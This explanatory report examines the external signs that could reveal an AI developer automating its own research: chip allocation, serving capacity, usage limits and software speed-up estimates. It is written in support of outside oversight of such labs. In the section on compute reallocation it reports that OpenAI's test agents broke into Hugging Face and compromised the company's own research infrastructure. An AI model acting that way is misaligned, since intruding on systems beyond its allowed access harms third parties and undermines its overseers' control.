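# Observable external signatures of an AI developer automating its own research

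## What outsiders are trying to detect

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of AI research and development, from writing code to choosing which experiments to run. The leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all do some of it. They build the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they now use their existing models for a growing share of that work. Most of this happens out of public view, often with an unreleased model, which the company uses only internally. Governments, rival firms, investors and independent researchers therefore have to rely on external signs, which are things that people outside a company can observe and that may change when it automates its research. Examples include the electricity a data center draws and the speed at which paying customers get their answers.

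*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University, divides AI research roughly by job. Research engineers write the code for experiments, make sure it does not crash, fix bugs and build datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve computer time. AI has helped most with coding so far. By late November 2026, according to the *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents were writing and running code, fixing research infrastructure and carrying out experiments. In some projects they also proposed and tested their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

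### Assistance, acceleration and a loop

People use "automation" for three rather different states of affairs, and an outsider who sees evidence of one can easily take it for another.

In the mildest case, AI assists researchers. They type less and finish tasks sooner, but the company's models may improve no faster than before, because the slowest remaining step limits overall speed (Amdahl's law). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that once AI was writing most of the company's code, human review became the new bottleneck.

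The next sign is measurable acceleration, expressed as a speed-up, which is the current pace of AI progress divided by the pace in a stated earlier period. A speed-up of two over 2024 means a year's worth of 2024 progress now takes six months. Because a company can also go faster by buying more computers, the relevant measure here is software progress, the capability gained from better algorithms and data with the amount of computing held equal. The evidence that acceleration has begun is mixed. The evaluation group METR, working from companies' internal data, estimates that models are improving about twice as fast as before, but the figure is hard to use without a date for "before". It comes from a German blog post, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), which summarizes AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The think tank IFP found in August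 2026 that Anthropic's benchmarking put its newest models on a steeper trend, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up.

People worry most about a feedback loop in which better AI does better research, the research produces still better AI, and under some conditions each round comes faster than the last. The mathematician I. J. Good named this an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. The newer phrase "recursive self-improvement" has more than one definition. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it even where humans still do almost all the work, whereas AISI keeps it for full automation with no human intervention, so two people who agree on the facts can disagree about whether it has started. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, judge that productivity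 gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found that researchers remain divided on whether an explosion can happen.

As of December 2026, public statements already establish that automation is under way. Anthropic writes that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and in September Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, reported the company's estimate that its Claude model leads about a quarter of its model research and development. OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Outsiders don't know how much of the work AI does, whether that includes choosing experiments, or how much faster the models improve as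 a result. For this information they depend on voluntary disclosures, which Toner and colleagues call patchy. Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, warn that substantial automation could occur "without external visibility". Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that automation will probably not "happen" on any one recognizable day.

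### How progress could accelerate on the same chips

In a software-only intelligence explosion, better algorithms and data accelerate AI progress while the stock of chips stays fixed. The most careful step-by-step case for it is *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) by Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI.

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just finished training can use the same machines to run many copies. Forethought estimated in March 2025 that a frontier model's training computers could run probably hundreds of thousands of copies. If each copy could do a human researcher's job, the developer would gain an enormous research staff without buying anything. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer today could potentially have the equivalent of at least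 millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. This assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than current ones. The first such systems may need to "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case the staff would start out much smaller.

That staff then looks for ways to make AI software more efficient. Ord writes the relation that matters as

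L = C × A

where L is the amount of AI labour, C the compute (chip time) devoted to research, and A the efficiency with which the software turns compute into work. Hold C fixed and double A, and the labour doubles. The enlarged staff goes looking for the next improvement, and so on round.

Whether this feedback loop speeds up or slows down depends on how fast good ideas get harder to find. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers double efficiency. The same chips can then run two researchers, and four after the next doubling.

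| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Papers needed if ideas get harder quickly | Months taken | Papers needed if ideas get harder slowly | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, progress slows down. If it needs only one and a half times as many, the intervals between doublings shrink by a quarter each time and add up to eight months, at which point the toy model gives infinite progress. Nobody expects that literally, because physical limits would slow progress first. The threshold between slowing down and speeding up is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

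Economists express this as r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates when r is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation, with no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. The estimates of r are based on little historical data.

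Each cycle of the loop also takes time. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, and Ord shows that growth cannot reach a vertical asymptote unless cycle times shrink rapidly towards zero. Forethought answers that a developer could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. With a thirtyfold gain, for instance, it could cut training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. Even if cycles do not shorten that quickly, Ord's result allows very fast growth.

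### The objection that experiments need compute

A million automated researchers would still have to share the same chips to test their ideas. Tom Davidson of Forethought, who takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, told the news site Transformer that limited compute was "the strongest objection" to it (*When AI starts writing itself*, 2025). In the same article, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI training-data startup Mechanize, went further and said that automating research effort alone would not drive enormous progress.

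The objection has some historical support. AI software improved quickly in years when compute was also growing quickly, and researchers may have been finding the easy improvements that each new scale of hardware made possible. If compute stopped growing, those easy improvements could run out.

Forethought has several replies. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. Researchers can also extrapolate from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. With plentiful AI labour, developers could catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it once the answer is clear. Some improvements, such as better prompts or better tools around a finished model, need little compute. Even so, the objection lowers Forethought's best guess for r from a range of about 1 to 4 to a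 range of about 0.5 to 2, which includes values on both sides of the tipping point.

Chan and colleagues identify the main question as whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible. Nobody outside the companies has the numbers to answer this question.

The amount of compute that experiments need also affects detection. If they need a great deal, a developer that automates its research will want more chip time and will have to buy it or take it from some other use, and either step may leave a trace. If experiments can stay small, automating research could change much less of what outsiders can see, so an explosion would probably be hardest to notice in the case where it is easiest to start.

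### Why counting chips falls short

Compute governance policies regulate AI through its hardware. Proposals include tracking who holds how many chips and requiring safety tests for models trained with more than a set amount of compute. This approach is attractive because chips are physical goods that somebody has to ship, install and power.

In a software-only explosion, developers don't buy or install new chips. A chip register would miss the growth because it measures C in Ord's equation, and all the growth is in A. Forethought concludes that measures centred on computing power would quickly go out of date for the leading developers, and that governments would have to follow companies' research progress and test their most powerful internal models. A large chip order is also no evidence of a loop, because developers keep buying chips for ordinary commercial reasons. IFP still recommends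 tracking American chip sales and developing ways to monitor compute remotely. Such figures are useful because they set an upper limit on estimates of how large an automated workforce could be at a given level of efficiency.

Given a fixed total of chip time, outsiders try to detect how a developer divides it among four uses. Research compute covers experiments, training and internal AI agents. Serving compute is used to answer customers' requests. Safeguards compute covers safety testing and monitoring models in use. Some capacity sits idle, either because of breakdowns or as a reserve for busy hours.

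Suppose a developer has 100 units of chip time and uses 45 for research, 40 for serving customers and 5 for safeguards, leaving 10 idle. To give research another 15, it must take them from the other three categories. The idle capacity supplies only 10, so the last 5 must come from serving customers, who may notice, or from safeguards, where outsiders probably wouldn't notice. However, software progress lets the developer serve the same customers on fewer chips, which frees capacity without making anyone's service worse. The developer can also switch research compute from experiments to AI agents without changing any of the four totals. Chan and colleagues want governments to obtain data on how research spending is divided between people, experiments and AI labour.

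### Reliability and delay

Two tests apply to every external sign. One is reliability, meaning how well the sign distinguishes a company whose research is accelerating through automation from one where the sign has another cause. The likelihood ratio measures reliability by dividing the probability of an observation if automation is accelerating research by its probability if it is not.

Suppose a developer tightens the usage limits on its paid product. An analyst judges that this would happen in 60% of quarters if automated research were accelerating and taking chips from customers, and in 40% of quarters otherwise, because the product is popular. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 40, or 1.5. If the analyst had previously put the chance of acceleration at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, the new odds are 1.5 to 4, or about 27%. If the limits had not tightened, the ratio would have been 40 to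 60 and the estimate would have dropped to about 14%. These numbers are invented, but weak evidence does shift an estimate by only a few points either way. Even a sign that accompanies every case of acceleration provides no evidence if it is equally common without acceleration.

The other test is delay, the time between a change inside a company and the moment outsiders can see it. The faster the change, the less delay is tolerable. Forethought works through a case in which software capacity first doubles in a month and r is 0.7, so progress slows and the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Someone reading figures three months old would be between two and three doublings behind, which is awkward but still leaves time to react. With r at 3, the later doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the whole series adds up to about 81 days. That is shorter than the three months covered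 by a company's quarterly accounts, though real training times and physical limits would stretch it out.

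## What changes inside a laboratory when AI does the research

Companies can measure four of the internal changes that an external sign might reflect: how long AI agents run, how many experiments each researcher completes, how much code engineers produce, and what the chips are used for. (An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running commands and reading the results.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published some of these figures in 2026, but they measured different things and chose what to disclose.

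### How much the agents run

The fullest account is *Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published on September 6, 2026. In it, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

At the start of the year, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of model time a day at the API prices outside developers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, though OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower.

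Until June, agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. OpenAI counts a workday as eight hours, so this is 24.8 hours of agent time, or about one agent running day and night for each researcher at work. Actual use is less even, and a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once.

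The ratio measures time, which is a poor guide to how much research gets done. An agent that writes a day's worth of code in ten minutes adds almost nothing to it, while an agent that spends eight hours stuck on a bug adds a full workday. OpenAI's definition of "researcher" also includes managers and people who build infrastructure, and its data miss some agent use. The company also has a commercial reason to publicize a high number, and it repeats the 3.1 figure in *The work now within reach*, an essay about why customers spend more as models improve.

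In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The number rose alongside use of Codex, the company's coding agent. But OpenAI's supply of chips also grew significantly over that period, and researchers with more chips can run more experiments with or without agents.

### Which jobs the agents do

OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a task list from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) to see what its researchers were delegating. The list has more than sixty tasks in six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. In January most of the output was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a very small share. That share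 may understate the agents' influence on decisions, because OpenAI measured the amount of text, and choosing an experiment takes very little text.

The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but people still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. So 3.1 agent-workdays are not equivalent to 3.1 extra researchers, and people can usefully run only as many agents as they have the attention to steer.

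Anthropic tested its models' research judgment on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed the models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models seem useful for catching mistakes, but not yet good enough to replace a researcher who is already choosing well.

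Given a well-defined problem, agents can already run a whole research project. In April 2026 Anthropic asked a group of them to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, less than one of OpenAI's heaviest users uses in three days. No outsider would find a project that small in a company's power draw or accounts.

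### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

In the second quarter of 2026, the average Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

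Companies that do no AI research are also producing more code. Anthropic notes that GitHub, where much of the world's software is built, recorded about a billion code commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. That is roughly fourteen times the average weekly rate in 2025.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has worked out what the eightfold figure would imply for research. His simplest model is

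research output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

where a is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which he sets at one half. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. The rest of the gain disappears because researchers also have to think, interpret results and talk to colleagues, and the model assumes that AI does not help with any of this.

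The answer barely depends on how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If extra code is a poor substitute, researchers would move their time away from coding, and total code could rise eightfold only if AI made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. Kwa's model then gives a gain of about 2.7. If extra code is a fairly good substitute, researchers would spend more of the day coding, so making each hour five times as productive would be enough for the eightfold rise, and the model gives a gain of about 2.9.

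Research also needs compute, so making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up research overall by a smaller factor. Kwa estimates that factor with a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher. If compute stays fixed, the rule takes the overall speedup to be the productivity gain raised to the power of 0.55, which here gives about 1.8.

Even this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per completed task when they were allowed to use AI. Agents also produce tools and tests that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, and some people may write more code just because it has become more fun. Kwa still thinks the gain per researcher is probably above two. His colleague Nate Rush is less sure. He points out that if AI code is one and a half times as long and about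 half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to two and a half times. The same formulas then give a gain of about 1.6 per researcher and an overall speed-up of about 1.3.

The eightfold figure is therefore compatible with research going either 30% or 80% faster. Both estimates fit Anthropic's judgment in April that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. Kwa's approach is still the right way to interpret the figure, but choosing between the two estimates would require internal data on how much of the new code is useful.

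### Google DeepMind's two accounts

At Google DeepMind, AI writes an even larger share of the code. Yet *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company's October safety report on its new model, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It adds that some components of R&D are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

According to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, AI had completed 91.3% of DeepMind's code changes as of September, but only 11.9% of the requests to merge code were fully autonomous. "Fully autonomous" means fewer than three rounds of human instruction, so even some of those involved a person. At least by the company's own account, the 91.3% figure would have been a badly misleading guide to the speed of DeepMind's research.

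By late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He made the remark in an interview with the Financial Times. Morris (2026), in the Arabic version of that interview, *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, reports that he also credited self-improvement with the faster pace of releases. Kavukcuoglu added that the gains had come gradually, from investments the lab had chosen six or seven months earlier.

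The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The News International describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, and the October report says that some of this is happening. The interview also came later, after a run of successful releases, when an executive would want to advertise the lab's methods. A lab has the opposite incentive in a safety report, since a finding of rapid acceleration would invite scrutiny. The October finding deserves more weight because it directly addresses overall speed, while Kavukcuoglu gave no measure of how much self-improvement had contributed. His timeline also suggests that outsiders in November were seeing the results of decisions made in the spring.

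More internal data would help, but they might not settle whether progress will accelerate or level off. Toner and colleagues found that experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so they may still disagree after seeing the same new evidence.

### The same chips on different work

Chips are scarce even inside the richest companies. Morris reports that part of Kavukcuoglu's job is to help settle disputes at Google over its in-house AI chips. The speed at which a company can move chips between uses matters for detection, and OpenAI's September account contains a rare measurement of it.

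In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. On July 20, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, the company shut down a service that its training depended on, then brought it back with significant new restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reorganized their work. Until August 6, most of the chip time in reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models, OpenAI's newest generation, went to testing the safety and security improvements.

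On August 7, OpenAI added further restrictions because preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking capabilities. Researchers now had to run it in higher-security environments. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. That rise offset about 85% of the fall, so the total across the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analyzed barely changed.

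OpenAI did not publish the number of chips, but the percentages imply the proportions. Of every 100 chips in these workloads, about 25 must have been running Astra-class models before August 7 and 75 running others. A week later, about 10 were running Astra-class models and 88 were running others, for a total of 98. Someone who could see only the total would have noticed at most a dip of about 2%, even though OpenAI's most advanced models lost well over half of their chips that week.

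A developer could also do the reverse, giving a powerful new model a much larger role in research by taking chips from older models, and the total would look just as flat. Figures for total chip use or electricity therefore can't confirm that a company has paused work on a dangerous model or rule out that it has sped up. A sudden shutdown like the one in July may be easier to see, although OpenAI doesn't report whether the chips sat idle or moved to work outside these figures. The August numbers cover one week and one kind of training, and moving chips between research and customer service could be harder.

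Automation can also shift research spending from people to computers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the capital share of research spending, which is roughly the part that goes on computers. This share should rise as agents take over work, but it would also rise if a company bought more chips for larger training runs.

The table pairs each internal change with the external sign it might produce and a reason why outsiders might see nothing.

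| Change inside the company | External sign it might produce | Why the sign might not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Agents run for more hours | Slower service or tighter usage limits for customers | The company takes the chips from experiments or older models |
| Researchers run more experiments | Larger chip orders and higher power draw | More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments |
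| Engineers produce more code | More frequent releases and product updates | Much of the code adds little, or human review holds it up |
| Chips move to the newest model | A jump in capability at the next release | The company keeps the model for internal use |
| Spending shifts from people to computers | Slower hiring while computing costs rise | The company expands its staff and its computing together |
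| Agents make discoveries that rivals could copy | Fewer papers and code releases | The company had already stopped publishing its best methods |
| Agents do more work without supervision | Accidents on other organizations' systems | The agents stay inside the company's network |
| Better algorithms arrive faster | Capability grows faster than compute can explain | Outsiders don't know how much compute the company used |

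## Serving capacity moved from customers to internal research

When a developer wants more computing power for research and has no new chips on the way, its largest reserve is usually the chips that answer customers' requests. These chips already have the company's models loaded, so the developer can run its own AI agents on them just by sending different requests. They also suit reinforcement learning. In Sozai's interview transcript *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, describes this kind of training as basically inference (running a model to get answers) with a reward attached. The chips are less useful for training a large new model from scratch, which needs thousands of chips wired closely together.

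Anthropic holds daily meetings to divide compute between model development, internal use and customers, according to Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026), the podcast's page for the interview. Rao says the company won't let compute for model development fall below a certain level, even if customers become harder to serve, and that it can change the division at fairly short notice. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic spent years building the software that assigns work to its chips.

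### How customers would notice

If requests arrive at the same rate but the company has fewer chips to serve them, it can let requests wait longer, turn some away, or use less computing power on each.

Longer waits are the easiest to measure. A tester sends the same request every hour and records how long the first word takes to arrive and how fast the rest follow. Waiting times respond unevenly to a cut. In the simplest textbook queue, with one server and requests arriving at random,

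average time per request = handling time / (1 − share of time the server is busy)

On a machine that is busy 80% of the time, a request takes five times as long as on an idle one, and at 90% it takes ten times as long. Losing a ninth of its capacity is enough to take a service from 80% to 90% busy. Real services spread requests over many chips and slow down less than this, but their delays also grow slowly at first and then sharply, so customers would notice the lost capacity first at the busiest hours. At night, when some serving chips have little to do, a developer could use them for research without anyone outside seeing a difference.

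Developers usually turn requests away by tightening usage limits. They publish some limits, but subscribers often see only a meter showing what percentage of their allowance they have used. A tester has to run the same job each week and record how far the meter moves to find out whether the allowance has shrunk. If a job that used 10% last month uses 20% now, either the allowance has halved or the model is doing more computing per job. Subscribers quickly notice when their allowance runs out sooner. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’*, from around the start of December 2026, reports how fast ChatGPT Plus users were using up new limits.

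The company could also make a smaller model the default, or let the same model "think" for less time. This is harder to detect, because a model's test scores vary by chance. A score of 80% on 400 questions has a margin of error of about four points, so a small decline would take repeated testing to confirm.

| Sign | How to measure it from outside | How soon it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Slower responses | Send identical requests every hour and time the answers | Within hours, at busy times first |
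| Tighter usage limits | Track published limits and run a fixed job against the meter | Within minutes to days |
| Smaller default models | Repeat a fixed test and compare scores and answer lengths | Days to weeks |
| Higher prices | Save the price lists and work out the cost of a fixed task | On the day of the change, which may come months after the shortage |
| Waitlists | Open new accounts and time how long access takes | Within days |
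| Retired models | Follow retirement notices | Often before the chips are free, since companies usually give notice |

Retiring an old model frees chips, because each model on offer needs its own, even when few people use it. Waitlists and higher prices disrupt existing customers less, since a waitlist affects only newcomers and a price rise may not apply to customers with contracts.

A developer also takes a legal risk if it cuts service quietly. Constantin (2026) reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*, that a US judge had let customers pursue some claims over Anthropic's advertising of "5x or 20x more usage". A company facing such lawsuits has reason to announce changes to its usage limits, which would make those changes easier to see.

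A company can change a usage limit without changing how much capacity its customers get. In October 2026 Anthropic dropped a five-hour cap for verified subscribers to its most expensive personal plan, but weekly allowances stayed the same, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Those customers could use their allowance faster but got no more of it. The weekly figure is therefore the better guide to how much computing a company has promised its subscribers.

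### How developers divide their compute

The number of chips serving customers limits how much computing capacity a developer could move to research. Outsiders mostly estimate this number from spending. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its 2024 spending, using press reports of documents that investors had seen. The reported figures were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which puts the total research bill at $2 billion. It then combined research with training because it didn't know where OpenAI drew the line between them.

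The result is about $5 billion for R&D and $1.8 billion for serving customers, or roughly 74% and 26%. The investor documents dated from September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection, and the serving figure probably leaves out Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI later estimated that the final training runs of released models accounted for only about a tenth of the $5 billion. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Automated researchers could expand much of that work.

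By 2025 the balance had shifted towards customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's split that year at roughly even. As a rough check, Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for R&D compute in 2025, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a reported total of $16.3 billion for cloud computing. That leaves about $7.3 billion for customers, a split of 55% for research and 45% for customers. Research spending rose by 80% that year even though its share fell by nearly twenty points, so the falling share did not mean that research was slowing.

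Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference. It also has figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. Both spent far more on research than on serving customers.

None of these estimates isolates the compute used for internal inference, the number that matters most for detecting automation. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose tracking how compute is distributed among training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and service to customers. Internal inference includes running the company's own coding and research agents. If it grows faster than inference for customers, the company may be automating its research, but if both grow together, the company may just be getting bigger. Estimates based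 on spending can't separate agents from experiments because both are counted as "R&D".

Even the full breakdown would produce false alarms. A jump in efficiency can shrink one category without any change in the work done, and pressure from investors can push compute towards paying customers. Chan and colleagues also warn that if one task that only humans can do is holding back the rest, automating it could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the distribution of compute.

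### What research would gain from halving the service

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide their compute among different uses. In its illustrative example of an unnamed company, 64% of compute goes to research that makes models more capable, 19% goes to serving customers, and 7% is idle. The remaining 10% goes to safeguards, other research, and customer traffic that later feeds into training.

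Suppose that company halves the share of its chips that serves customers. Research's share rises from 64% to 73.5%, an increase of about 15%. The company would have to turn away or slow down an enormous number of requests, and customers would notice almost at once. If its stock of chips were tripling every year, research would gain the same 15% in under seven weeks without any change in the shares.

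The gain depends heavily on the starting split. The table applies the same cut to the estimates above, treating dollars as a stand-in for chip time.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Serving compute | Gain to R&D from halving service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and Larsen's example | 64 units | 19 units | 15% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 18% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion | about $7.3 billion | 41% |
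| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 33% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 13% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 2% |

With OpenAI's 2025 split, halving the service would give research as much extra compute as nearly four months of growth at the same rate. That would be more tempting to a company that thinks it is close to a breakthrough. But revenue from customers also pays for the chips. Forlini reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about twice its total compute bill, so a deep cut to service would soon threaten its ability to pay for the computers it had moved to research. A developer would accept that risk only if it expected very large gains from a few months of extra research.

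### Why a growing company need not cut anything

A company that is adding chips can give research a larger share of them without reducing the capacity that serves customers. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electricity it can draw, roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, rising from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts of similar growth in 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic.

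A company with Dean and Larsen's shares might grow its fleet from 100 units to 300 in a year. If it keeps 19 units for customers, their share falls from 19% to about 6%, though they have as many chips as before. If the 17 units outside research and serving triple with the fleet, to 51, research gets the remaining 230, up from 64. Research would have had 192 if every use had kept its original share. Freezing the service therefore gives research 20% more compute than even growth would, without taking anything from existing customers. This is a larger gain than research got from halving the service on a fixed fleet.

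This works only if demand stays flat or serving efficiency rises as quickly as demand. Rao says that a new Claude model can sometimes be served several times more efficiently than the one before, so the same chips can handle some growth in traffic. Those gains would not have been enough in early 2026. Epoch reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in a single quarter, and a company that added no serving chips during such growth would have had to turn customers away. The quiet approach suits a developer whose products are growing slowly, or one that reserves its best model for internal use and so never creates customer demand for it.

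OpenAI doesn't seem to have taken this route in 2025. Its spending on serving customers roughly quadrupled that year, faster than its fleet grew.

Internal agents may not need much compute. Suppose OpenAI had 2,000 researchers who each used an average of $4,000 of model time a day at customer prices, several times what its median researcher used in August 2026. That would total $8 million a day. Epoch reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $137 million a day, so the agents would account for about 6% of that spending, or less if their usage were valued at what it costs OpenAI. The headcount and average usage are assumptions, but the total would have to be several times higher before running the agents noticeably reduced the compute available to customers. This estimate excludes the experiments the agents start, which could use far more compute.

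### How often demand causes the same shortage

AI developers have repeatedly run short of chips since the start of 2025, and the usual explanation has been high customer demand. In February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was out of GPUs (the chips most AI runs on) and would offer GPT-4.5 to its highest-paying subscribers first. A month later, OpenAI temporarily limited image generation because so many people were using it. In July, Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, blaming people who ran its coding tool around the clock or shared and resold accounts.

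In May 2026, Epoch found that computing was in short supply and that GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% that year, most likely because OpenAI and Anthropic were growing fast. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a large data center, from xAI, a rival developer. Techopedia likened the industry's behavior to panic-buying and reported that Anthropic would soon be running Claude for customers on Colossus. According to Sacra, a technology research firm, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter to $9.86 billion in the third. The ratio of revenue to that spending fell from 2.08 to 1.72. Anthropic blamed its lower margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute.

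That last episode shows that a company short of chips may pay a high price for more instead of rationing its customers' use. If it also paid for more chips to run automated research, outsiders might see no change in service.

Demand also only partly explains any shortage. When Altman said that OpenAI was out of GPUs, the company was spending at least as much on R&D compute as on serving customers. It could have served more people by doing less research, just as Anthropic could by going below the minimum that Rao describes. Rao says that the compute Anthropic's own staff use could support billions of dollars of revenue if it went to customers instead. A company can therefore truthfully blame a shortage on demand while protecting a growing research program, so the stated cause is weak evidence of how it divided its chips.

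### Telling diversion from a rush of customers

Outsiders should be able to tell a surge in demand from a diversion of chips to research by comparing service quality with traffic. When demand surges, service gets worse while traffic rises, often just after a popular launch. If a company moves chips to research, service should get worse even though traffic is flat. Outsiders can estimate traffic from website visits, app downloads and public usage counts from services that pass requests to many different models. The test is imperfect because tight usage limits also hold traffic down.

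Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to some developers' models, which allows a second comparison. Epoch notes that a developer may lack operational control over the chips these partners use, and so be unable to move them to research. Such chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. If Claude slowed down on Anthropic's own service but ran at its usual speed through Amazon, the shortage would probably be confined to chips that Anthropic controls. Moving chips to research could cause that, but so could a surge of subscribers, who use Anthropic's own apps.

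A large new data center should relieve a shortage caused by demand, at least for a while. Usage limits that stay tight for months after one opens are therefore more suspicious than limits that tighten in the week of a product launch.

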